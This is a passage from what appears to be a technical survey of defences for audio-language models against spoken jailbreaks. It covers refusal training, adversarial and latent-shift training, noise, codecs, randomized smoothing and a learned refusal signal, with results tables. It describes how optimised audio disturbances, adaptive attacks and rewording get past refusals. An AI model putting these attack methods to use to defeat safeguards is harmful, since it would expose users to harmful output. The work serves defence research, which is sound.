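For fully spoken requests, DPO on text alone did almost as well as DPO with synthetic vectors. The vectors helped far more when a typed instruction referred to a harmful phrase in the audio. That test has the same form as the training examples, so it favours the method.

Supervised training with synthetic vectors lowered the spoken chat score from 5.47 to 4.87 and also lowered scores on questions about sounds and music. DPO did not lower the spoken chat score, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its comparison with the original model. They recommend DPO, although it left about twice as many harmful answers to spoken requests as supervised training did. The chat score measures over-refusal only indirectly, since a model can also lose points by giving worse answers.

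### Preference and reinforcement learning

Experiments on text suggest that preference training can make refusals more selective. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, direct preference optimization (DPO) after supervised training reduced false refusals to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. Supervised training had made the refusals more fluent, but DPO did not improve fluency further because it rewards a refusal for being better than the alternative, not for being well written.

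Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a rule scores them, can still cause over-refusal, and the choice of harmless training examples affects how much. When Xue and colleagues trained a text model this way with general harmless instructions, its refusals on a set of harmless requests rose from 10% to 67%. With the cleaned requests as harmless data, the rate was 18%. On another benchmark, the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse fell from 84.6% to 0.3% with the general instructions and to 9.7% with the cleaned requests.

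There is much less evidence for speech. A 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists three defences that train an audio model's weights. Of these, only SEA used preference training, and it trained on synthetic vectors. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also uses preference training on voice models, but to improve the content and expressiveness of spoken replies. *Rebellion* (2025) instead trains audio models to reason about a request before they answer.

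### Voices, languages and conversations

The reshaping experiments used synthetic American voices for training, and SEA used no voices for training and synthetic ones for testing. Neither shows whether the new refusals hold for people who have other accents or who hesitate and rephrase mid-question. Matched pairs may be especially sensitive to poor recognition because the harmful and harmless versions can differ by a single word, such as "befriend", and a model that misrecognizes that word has little else to distinguish them.

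Other languages pose a particular problem for reshaping, which raises the score of "I". Most English refusals open with that word, but refusals in other languages may begin differently. "I" can also open a helpful answer, such as "I would start with the brakes." Developers would need to choose opening tokens and check over-refusal separately for each language.

The harmless test questions also came from text. Yang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, who created AOR-Bench, point out that such questions can't show whether a model wrongly refuses an alarming sentence that background sound makes harmless.

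These experiments also trained and tested models on single requests. Feng and colleagues describe newer benchmarks in which a harmful instruction appears partway through a harmless conversation, or a speaker gradually weakens the model's refusals over many turns. Training data for such cases would need to include whole conversations, some of them harmless ones on the same subjects. Reshaping was designed for harmful questions asked directly, and Yang and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and adversarial audio may still bypass it.

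## Training on adversarial and noisy audio

Refusals learned from clean recordings can fail when an attacker optimises the waveform until the model complies. Adversarial training adds these altered recordings to the training data. In two tests on audio-language models, it sharply reduced harmful answers under optimised attacks, but neither test measured how often the models refused harmless requests. Speech recognisers trained this way have failed against alterations unlike those they were trained on.

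### The training loop

Each round has two steps. A program first disturbs a recording x of a harmful request so that the current model becomes more likely to agree. The developer then updates the weights θ so that the model refuses the disturbed recording:

$$\delta^* \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, \text{agreement}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, \text{refusal}\big)$$

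Here ℓ is the same loss as in ordinary refusal tuning. The program computes new disturbances throughout training, because a model that resists one disturbance may still fail against another.

*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) alternated one training pass through the perturbed harmful recordings with one through harmless questions and ordinary answers, to keep the model helpful. The training data included 6,600 harmful recordings, about 4 hours of synthetic speech, and up to 160,000 harmless ones, about 150 hours.

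The harmful set is small partly because the loop takes a lot of computation. For the larger of their two models, the program adjusted each disturbance 50 times before every weight update. Each adjustment requires a forward and backward pass through the model, so a harmful example took roughly 50 times as much computation as it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Results with four hours of harmful speech

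Alexos and colleagues built their models from a conformer, a common type of speech encoder, and Google's FLAN-T5 text model in two sizes, 800 million and 3 billion parameters, both small by current standards. They compared adversarial training with ordinary safety tuning, which used the same harmful requests without disturbances. The attacker had full access to each finished model and optimised the disturbance against it. The table shows the larger model's share of safe answers as the attack's step size increased.

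| Training of the larger model | No attack (%) | One-twentieth of the largest step (%) | Half the largest step (%) | Largest step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1 | 41.5 | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 97.0 | 81.2 | 60.6 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial training | 100.0 | 93.9 | 77.3 | 71.2 |

The test had only 66 requests. Under the strongest attack, the 95% intervals are about 6% to 22% without safety training, 37% to 60% after ordinary tuning, and 59% to 81% after adversarial training. Adversarial training's 22.7-point advantage over ordinary tuning could be as small as 6 points or as large as 39.

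Errors by the automatic judge add more uncertainty. It caught only 65% of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe in a sample of 100. If a judge's rates of misses and false alarms are known, the true share of harmful answers can be estimated as

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{judged share} - \text{false alarms}}{1 - \text{false alarms} - \text{misses}}$$

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to an attack on Qwen2-Audio. Their judge missed 13.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9.5% of harmless ones. Correcting for these errors raised the estimated attack success rate from 76.7% to about 87%.

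Alexos and colleagues don't give the judge's false-alarm rate. If it were zero, correcting for the harmful answers the judge missed would lower the share of safe answers under the strongest attack from 71% to 56% for the adversarially trained model, and from 48% to 21% for the ordinarily tuned one. The same correction gives an impossible 135% harmful answers for the model without safety training, so the judge must have detected more than 65% of that model's harmful answers, and its accuracy varied between models. The published safety rates are probably too high, by an unknown amount.

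The amount of harmless data also affected safety. With 25 hours of it, the larger adversarially trained model gave safe answers 18.2% of the time under the strongest attack, compared with 48.5% after ordinary tuning. The adversarially trained model's rate rose to 60.6% with 50 hours and 71.2% with 150. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, at 33.3%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary tuning. Its rate fell to 19.7% with 150 hours, a drop that Alexos and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

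Adversarial training blocked more attacks on the larger model than ordinary tuning did, but it barely slowed those that succeeded, which needed an average of 19 steps rather than 17. The test attack was the same kind as the training attack, with the same step size and, for the larger model, the same number of steps. Running it for 100 steps instead made little difference to most models.

Adding speech made the text models less safe, and later safety training mostly or entirely reversed the loss, although Alexos and colleagues conclude that adding speech did not reduce safety. Without any attack, the text-only versions gave safe answers to 91.2% of requests for the smaller model and 97.8% for the larger. The speech versions scored 48.4% and 59.1% before safety training, about 40 points lower. Ordinary tuning raised these scores to 85.3% and 97.0%, and adversarial training raised them to 90.7%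 and 100%. The comparison is imperfect because the paper describes the text-only models as already fine-tuned for safety.

The study doesn't test how the models respond to harmless requests. For the larger model, 86% of answers to the harmful questions were relevant after adversarial training and 83% after ordinary tuning, so irrelevant replies don't explain the gain. But a refusal can count as relevant, so a model that refused every question about chemistry could still score well.

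### Training against shifts inside the model

During training, *Rebellion* (November 2025) disturbs the model's internal activations instead of the waveform. It builds on reasoning training, which teaches Qwen2-Audio to write out its reasoning before it answers. The training data included 1,000 harmful questions with safety reasoning and refusals, and 2,000 harmless questions, half of them grade-school maths problems.

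Reasoning training stopped all harmful answers to plain requests but not to jailbreaks. The researchers compared the model's activations for the same requests with and without an optimised sound attached, and found that the sound shifted the activations slightly. After the shift, "Sure" was the model's most likely next word for at least 74% of requests, up from none.

They therefore trained the model to refuse even when the worst possible shift ε, up to a size ρ, is added to its activations:

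$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta,\epsilon) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}(\theta)$$

The inner maximum looks for the shift that most disrupts the safety reasoning, and the outer minimum trains the model to reason safely despite it. The harmless examples receive no shift. Finding the exact worst case at every step would be slow, so the method estimates it from the gradient g of the safety loss with respect to the activations. For a small shift, the loss changes by about g·ε, which is largest when ε points along g:

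$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, g is (3, 4) and ρ is 10. The length of g is 5, so the estimated worst shift is (6, 8), which raises the loss by about 50. Finding this shift takes one extra backward pass through the model, compared with the 50 adjustments that Alexos and colleagues used.

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Plain requests, harmful answers (%) | Reworded requests, harmful answers (%) | Optimised audio, harmful answers (%) | Maths questions correct (%) | Biology questions correct (%) |
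|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 68.6 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 28.0 |
| Reasoning training | 0 | 50.6 | 26.25 | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| *Rebellion* | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 36.3 | 46.1 |

Giving the safety examples more weight in ordinary reasoning training did not achieve this. At the highest weight, harmful answers under the optimised attack rose to 87.5%, and the model answered far fewer maths questions correctly.

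The protection weakened as the added audio grew longer. The results in the table are for about 3 seconds of added audio. With 6 seconds, the rate of harmful answers was 8.75% for *Rebellion* and 85% for reasoning training. With 12 seconds, the rates were 32.5% and 90%. All the published rates for this attack are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 requests. If so, the 1.25% rate is one harmful answer, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7%, and the interval for 32.5% is about 23% to 43%.

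With 12 seconds of added audio, 65% of the answers began with "Sure", but only half as many were harmful. In one example in the paper, the model agrees to help, then resumes its reasoning, identifies the request as malicious and refuses. A model whose refusals depend only on the opening words could not recover in this way. The researchers optimised the attack separately against each model, but only to make the model skip its reasoning and start by agreeing. The results don't show how *Rebellion* would do against an adaptive attack that accounted for the resumed reasoning.

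The size of the shift, ρ, needs careful tuning. At ρ = 1, 13.4% of reworded requests still got harmful answers. At ρ = 100, harmful answers under the optimised attack rose to 28.75%, and even plain requests sometimes got harmful answers. The researchers suggest that the safety loss becomes too hard to reduce at that size. To measure the effect on harmless use, they report accuracy on maths and biology questions, but not over-refusal.

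Work on text models supports this idea. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that small shifts in hidden activations can bring back unsafe answers, and that training with such shifts makes refusals more stable without reducing general ability. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that adversarial examples built around fixed harmful replies are too uniform to represent real jailbreaks. That criticism applies to Alexos and colleagues, who optimised every disturbance towards a stock phrase of agreement, but less to *Rebellion*, which looks for any shift that disrupts the safety reasoning.

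### Training the encoder, the backbone or both

A disturbance succeeds when it moves the model's representation of a recording across a boundary between two decisions. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, write a condition under which it must fail:

$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x)\rVert < m(x)$$

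Here z is the encoder's representation and m is the distance from z(x) to the nearest boundary. If the disturbance moves the representation by 2 units and the boundary is 3 units away, the decision can't change. Training the encoder can reduce the movement, while training the layers after it can move the boundary. Mousavi and colleagues derived the condition for simple classifiers. A backbone's boundary between refusing and complying is far more complicated, but both kinds of training are still possible.

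Hardening the encoder would address attacks that need only the encoder, such as the targeted one in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025). A developer could also reuse a hardened encoder in several products.

Mousavi and colleagues trained three public encoders on 100 hours of speech without labels, before choosing any task. For each recording, they searched for the disturbance that most changed the representations in the encoder's layers, then trained the encoder to reduce that change while keeping its representations of clean speech close to the originals. They then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers to recognise keywords, intents, speakers and emotions. The attacker had full access to the encoder and classifiers and could add disturbances with up to one-thousandth of the speech's energy. The table gives averages over the four tasks for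 one encoder, Wav2Vec2.

| What adversarial training changed | Accuracy on clean speech (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1 | 2.4 |
| Encoder, aiming to stabilise the last layer | 83.2 | 24.9 |
| Encoder, aiming to stabilise every layer | 84.0 | 46.1 |
| The same, plus wider margins in the classifier | 82.9 | 50.4 |
| Encoder and classifier together, for each task | 81.6 | 63.0 |

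Training both parts for each task gave the best protection but took 10.7 GPU hours per task. The encoder-first method took 18.9 hours once, plus 0.37 hours per task, so it takes less total time for two or more tasks.

Reducing how far an attack moves the encoder's representations isn't enough to keep the model accurate. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the requirement to preserve clean representations, movement under attack fell by 93%, more than with the full method. But the encoder had become stable partly by losing information, so accuracy on clean speech dropped by 20.8 points and accuracy under attack reached only about 16%.

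None of the four tasks involves refusing a request, so we can't predict from these results how many spoken jailbreaks a hardened encoder would stop. The classifiers also combine all the encoder's layers, so stabilising every layer may help less in an audio-language model whose projector uses only the last one.

The opposite approach is to freeze the encoder and train the layers after it. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) does this for speech translation. It mixes the embeddings of adversarial text into those of clean speech and trains the rest of the model on the mixture, because adversarial text is much easier to produce than adversarial audio. This resembles SEA's use of synthetic vectors to teach refusals. Freezing the encoder leaves its weaknesses in place, so the later layers have to tolerate any changes in its output that an attack causes.

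The audio-language studies don't show whether training the encoder, the backbone or both is best for refusals. Alexos and colleagues trained LoRA adapters but don't state which of these parts they added them to. *Rebellion* targets shifts in the model's hidden layers and doesn't compare training different parts. A direct comparison would train three copies of the same model on the same disturbed recordings, updating only the encoder in one, only the backbone in another, and both in the third.

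### Attacks that differ from the training attack

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) showed that disturbances computed on a public recogniser such as Whisper also work on privately fine-tuned copies. Across four recognisers and three languages, the disturbances raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Standard adversarial training helped, but left error rates too high for practical use.

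Nafez and colleagues got better results by training against disturbances computed on the fixed public model and keeping the fine-tuned model's representation of disturbed speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech. Because an attacker who knew this method could train a similar copy and attack that instead, the team added disturbances computed from both the public and the fine-tuned model. The complete method reduced the average error rate under attacks from the public model to 27.8%, though a version without the added disturbances protected somewhat better against those attacks.

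Adversarial training can give little protection against a different kind of disturbance. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested Whisper-small before and after adversarial training. Under a standard attack that adds noise to the waveform, training cut the model's word error rate on English from 61.1% to 8.7%. Under a second attack, which altered the speech's features and resynthesised the recording instead of adding noise, the rate fell only from 75.4% to 71.3%. People who transcribed the altered recordings made about 5 errors per 100 words.

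These experiments concern transcription, where the attacker only has to cause mistakes. A spoken jailbreak may be harder because it has to preserve the request and also obtain a harmful answer. But the experiments show why a defence tested only on its training attack can look much stronger than it is. The adversarially trained FLAN-T5 models have been tested only against additive disturbances, so their results don't show how well they would resist resynthesised speech or an unusual voice.

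### Does robustness to ordinary noise help?

Developers often add traffic, chatter and echo to training recordings so that a model works in noisy places. *HuBERT-VIC* (Ahn, Jang and Kim, 2025), for example, adjusts an encoder's representations of noisy speech so that it copes with different types of noise. If training on noisy audio also protected against attacks, developers could avoid the computationally demanding search for adversarial disturbances.

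There is a simple reason to expect only limited protection. Suppose a model's decision depends on a score that changes by g·δ when a disturbance δ is added to n audio samples. For a disturbance of fixed energy, the worst direction changes the score by ‖g‖‖δ‖, while random noise typically changes it by about

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a linear model, an optimised disturbance moves the score about √n times as far as random noise of equal energy, where n is the number of audio samples. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, that is about 126 times as far. Real models aren't linear and real noise isn't purely random, but a model can tolerate loud traffic and still fail on a faint optimised signal.

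Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four speech recognisers with and without background noise, echo and changes of speed. They then attacked each with full access, trying to make it transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. With noise training, the attack success rate fell from 88.3% to 74.0% for one recogniser and from 98.3% to 96.0% for another, and stayed at 100% for the remaining two. Successful attacks on the first two also needed louder disturbances. Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves robustness and should be routine. It did no serious harm in their tests, but the attacks still succeeded at least 74% of the time, so it offers little protection against them.

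*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper's resistance to random noise did not carry over to adversarial noise. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, later compared recognisers on both. Whisper-large was the most robust to ordinary problems such as noise, accents and echo, while Wav2Vec2-large did poorly. Under attack, which of the two did better depended on the kind of attack. Attacks optimised for each recording raised Whisper-large's word error rate by 53.6 points and Wav2Vec2-large's by 31.1, while a single disturbance reused across many recordings raised them by 6.2 and 16.6 points respectively.

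There is some evidence that adversarial training also helps recognisers with ordinary audio. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) found that training on adversarial examples made a recogniser better at handling ordinary noise and differences between microphones. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), adversarial training improved transcription of clean speech by 1.8 points and helped slightly with white noise, but the recogniser's word error rate under attack was still 55%.

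## Cleaning the input, adding noise and randomized smoothing

An optimised disturbance often stops working if the recording changes slightly before it reaches the model. Developers can therefore defend a model without retraining it by altering every incoming recording. Noise and compression have blocked most optimised attacks when the attacker didn't expect them, but far fewer when the attacker planned for them. They do little against reworded requests, because they leave the words intact.

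### Adding random noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how strong speech is relative to noise, in decibels (dB). For speech samples x and noise samples n,

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and the noise 0.001. The speech then has 100 times the amplitude and 10,000 times the energy of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 40 dB. If the speech level stays the same, each 20 dB drop in the ratio means the noise's amplitude is ten times larger.

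In *SpeechGuard*, an early study of spoken jailbreaks, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built four models that answer spoken questions, using FLAN-T5 and Mistral as backbones. Fifteen people recorded 180 harmful questions. A white-box attacker then optimised a barely perceptible disturbance for each recording, on average 62 to 68 dB quieter than the speech. As a defence, the team added random noise at four levels. The table shows the attack success rate.

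| Model | No noise (%) | 60 dB (%) | 48 dB (%) | 30 dB (%) | 24 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAN-T5, trained on transcription first | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, trained on transcription first | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a safety-tuned backbone | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At 60 dB, the noise was about as faint as the disturbance, yet it stopped most attacks. Random noise that faint should barely affect a model's decision, so the attacks had probably only just succeeded. Peri and colleagues ended each attack at the first harmful answer, which would leave the model close to refusing. An attacker who continued past that point might have found disturbances that survived the noise.

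The noise also reduced the models' share of helpful answers to 100 harmless questions by 7 to 12 percentage points at the two levels tested, 60 and 30 dB. For the Mistral model with the safety-tuned backbone, the share fell from 81% to 73% at 60 dB and 69% at 30 dB. The study doesn't separate wrongful refusals from other unhelpful answers.

Noise can even cause harmful answers. SpeechGPT had responded safely to 158 of the recordings, but when the team added random noise to each one three times, about a fifth got a harmful answer at least once.

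Peri and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on one FLAN-T5 model protected by noise at 24 dB. It succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the attack that ignored the defence. The disturbance had to be much louder, only 10 dB below the speech, which the researchers count in the defence's favour. Loudness is a problem for an attacker who has to hide the sound from bystanders, but not for a user trying to jailbreak a model with their own recording.

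Later results for noise varied by model. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested noise against an attack that adds an optimised sound after the request. Adding noise cut the attack success rate from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni. It also raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on ordinary speech from 6.9% to 12.1%.

### Compression and neural codecs

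Compression formats such as MP3 and Opus discard details that listeners would hardly notice, so they may also remove a faint adversarial disturbance. A neural codec learns which details to keep. Its encoder turns the recording into vectors and approximates each vector with entries from a series of codebooks. It picks the closest entry from the first codebook, then the entry from the next codebook that is closest to the remaining error, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the waveform from these entries.

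Suppose a vector is just the number 7.3. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the second contains the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and the third contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The codec picks 5, then 2, then 0.5, for a total of 7.5. If a disturbance changes 7.3 to 7.4, the codec picks the same values and the disturbance disappears. More codebooks would reproduce the speech more accurately but could also preserve more of the disturbance.

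*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the neural codec EnCodec stopped almost all attacks. The researchers had optimised a sound that made Qwen2-Audio output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs. After compression to between 1.5 and 12 kilobits per second, the sound never worked. At 24 kilobits per second, the lightest compression, the original file still worked half the time, but a version played through a laptop and recorded on a phone failed at every compression setting. When a standard noise-reduction program was used at full strength instead, the original file worked 70% of the time.

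The test used one wake phrase, not harmful requests, and the attacker hadn't prepared for the codec. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on audio-language models can survive compression.

Experiments on speech recognisers show that a weak adaptive test can make a codec look safer than it is. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested a faint disturbance that raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. Opus lowered the rate to 19.2%, and EnCodec at the same bitrate lowered it to 10.5%. With a standard adaptive attack at five times the amplitude, the error rate with EnCodec was only 7.1%. A louder attack designed for the codec should do at least as much damage, so this one was probably poorly optimised. The codec's choices change in jumps, which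 makes attacks hard to optimise. A stronger attack that accounted for those choices did much more damage and largely removed the advantage of the codec settings that had looked best.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps. Diffusion purification first adds noise to the incoming recording x, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. The noisy version is

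$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the recording remains. If x and ε are equally loud, a = 0.99 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB, and a = 0.5 gives 0 dB. The noise should drown out the disturbance, and the diffusion model should restore only what normal speech contains. If there is too little noise, the disturbance may survive. If there is too much, the model has to guess some of the sounds, and a wrong guess could turn a harmful word into a harmless one or the reverse.

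Peri and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Sadasivan and colleagues did not test diffusion purification on their audio-language models. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tried a simpler version on speech recognisers. Adding noise raised one recogniser's word error rate from 5.7% to 35%, and a conventional filter brought it down to 19%. A neural speech enhancer did worse than the filter, probably because it had been trained on everyday noise instead of random noise. Diffusion models usually learn to remove random noise, so they may be better suited to the task.

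### Randomized smoothing

With a single noisy copy of a recording, the model's decision depends partly on chance. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies and uses the most common decision. If the majority is large enough, no disturbance below a certain size can change the result, because it shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly and most copies still lead to the same decision.

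For a model f that chooses between a few decisions k, the smoothed model g and its certified radius R are

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\big[f(x+\epsilon)=k\big], \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, and p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning decision. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% gives 0, 84.1% gives 1 and 97.7% gives 2.

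Take a one-second recording with 16,000 samples and a typical amplitude of 1. As a vector, its length is √16,000, or about 126. If σ is 0.02 and the model refuses at least 97.7% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.04. No disturbance shorter than 0.04 can overturn the vote to refuse. In decibels, this is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{126}{0.04} \approx 70\text{ dB}$$

The added noise is at 34 dB, so its amplitude is about 63 times that of the largest disturbance the guarantee covers.

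A large radius requires many copies. Even if the model refuses all of 100 copies, its refusal probability is only certain to be at least 93.3% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If it refuses all of 10,000, the lower bound rises to 99.93% and the radius to 3.2σ.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 noisy copies to certify a spoken-keyword classifier. With noise of σ = 0.02, it classified 92.1% of clips correctly with a guarantee, and the median guarantee covered disturbances up to 66 dB below the speech. The attacks in SpeechGuard were about that faint, except for its adaptive attack, which was far louder at 10 dB below the speech.

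The guarantee also depends on where developers add the noise. If they add it to a spectrogram, the guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram, not to the waveform. Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of environmental sounds with noise on the spectrogram and 65.5% with noise on the waveform, but the two figures can't be ranked because they concern different kinds of change.

Nobody appears to have certified the robustness of an audio-language model. The earlier work on certified robustness for audio that Park and colleagues cite covers only speech and speaker recognition.

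### Why a refusal is easier to certify than an answer

Majority voting needs a small number of possible outcomes. When Olivier and Raj ran a speech recogniser on 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different transcripts, so none had a majority. Choosing the most common transcript gave a word error rate of 69%, compared with 63% for a single noisy copy. Voting word by word lowered the rate to 50%. A chatbot's answers would vary at least as much, and 100 refusals might all be worded differently. But if a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, there are only two possible outcomes.

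*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images. The method adds noise to the image, leaves the text unchanged, and has another language model label each answer. With 100 noisy copies of the image, the certified radius was about half as large as with 10,000. On four A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. A spoken assistant would add a similar delay to every reply it checked.

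Smoothing could not certify some of the harmful prompts as safe, because LLaVA gave harmful answers to most of their noisy copies. The method can only protect refusals that the model already gives reliably.

Seferis and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds even if the judge makes mistakes, provided it is wrong less than half the time and equally often in both directions. Real judges can err more often in one direction than the other. The judge used by Alexos and colleagues missed 35% of unsafe answers in a sample. If a judge with that miss rate and no false alarms labeled 90% of answers harmless, only about 85% would actually be harmless, and the certified radius should be about 1.0σ, not 1.3σ.

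The vote also produces only a label, so the service still has to choose a response to send. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a defence for text models, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and returns one of the answers from the majority group.

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, instead chose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across ten noisy copies of a typed prompt. The model then generated the rest normally, on the assumption that an answer that starts as a refusal will usually stay one. For Vicuna-13B, a text model, this cut the success rate of an optimised text attack from 94% to 9%, but it also cut the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 47% to 31.4%. The method has no certified radius, but developers could try it on an audio encoder's vectors.

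### Accents and rewording are outside the radius

The certified radius is the limit on the total energy of a change to the signal. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) found that smoothing also worked well in speaker recognition against attacks with a different kind of size limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover those attacks.

A change of accent alters the waveform far too much for such a guarantee to cover. Even if two people say the same sentence equally loudly, their waveforms will hardly line up. In the one-second example, two unrelated waveforms would be about 179 apart, roughly 4,500 times the certified radius of 0.04. With the same 97.7% vote, certifying a radius that large would require noise with about 90 times the amplitude of the speech, which would make the words inaudible. Rewording a request also changes the waveform.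 The smoothed model might still refuse in both cases, but without a guarantee.

### A learned signal that triggers refusal

ALMGuard adds a signal optimised to make the model refuse. Jin and colleagues suspected that certain input patterns trigger refusals in safety-trained models, and searched for one fixed signal that would trigger them for any harmful recording.

They added the signal to the spectrogram, which has 128 frequency bands. For the search, they took 50 harmful recordings, applied three attacks to each, and adjusted the signal to make a standard refusal more likely. The model's weights stayed fixed. In symbols, the search is

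$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(M + m\odot\delta),\ \text{refusal}\big)\Big], \qquad |m\odot\delta| \le 0.5$$

where M is the spectrogram of an attacked recording, δ is the signal, and ℓ is low when the model is likely to refuse. The mask m is 1 in the bands that receive the signal and 0 elsewhere. After the search, the same signal goes into every recording, which takes almost no computing time.

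To choose the bands, the team measured how strongly each one affected refusal and transcription, then divided the refusal score by the transcription score. For example, a band that scores 6 for refusal and 2 for transcription has a ratio of 3, while a band that scores 8 for both has a ratio of 1. The method ranks the first band higher, even though the second affects refusals more.

For most models, they kept the 48 bands with the highest ratios. On Qwen2-Audio, a signal in all 128 bands raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%, while a signal in 48 bands raised it to only 8.7%. The average attack success rate over three attacks was 14.4% with all the bands and 16.6% with 48.

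Other researchers have since retested ALMGuard. The table gives the original results, as attack success rates averaged over four models.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Random noise (%) | Prompt with two example refusals (%) | ALMGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised sound after the request | 53.5 | 15.0 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
| Optimised disturbance over the request | 68.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 |
| Optimised sound before the request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |
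| Repeated rewording by another model | 39.1 | 35.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 18.3 | 21.2 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| Average | 41.6 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 14.6 |

The 4.6% highlighted in the paper's abstract is the result for one attack. ALMGuard did best against all three optimised sounds, including one that the search hadn't used. The prompt with two example refusals worked better against the other three attacks, which rely on wording.

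Band selection didn't work for every model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, signals in fewer bands failed to stop reworded requests, so the defense used all 128 bands. The quality score for the model's answers to ordinary audio questions then fell from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10, and repeated rewording still succeeded 51.2% of the time.

The search used no harmless recordings, and Jin and colleagues don't report over-refusal. Their transcription results provide some indirect evidence. Two safety prompts raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate to 33.1% and 15.8%, which the researchers think happened because the model refused to transcribe ordinary speech. The rate with ALMGuard was 8.7%, which suggests that it rarely caused such refusals. But the recordings were audiobook readings, so they don't test how the model would respond to harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

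Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that the protection should extend to new attacks. With n training recordings, they bound the average loss on new attacks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\text{loss on new attacks} \le \text{loss in training} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 150 recordings and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.11. The bound assumes that new attacks resemble the training attacks, but an attacker can use different ones. It also assumes that the signal was fixed before anyone saw the recordings, but the researchers optimised the signal on those recordings. The bound is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a certified radius.

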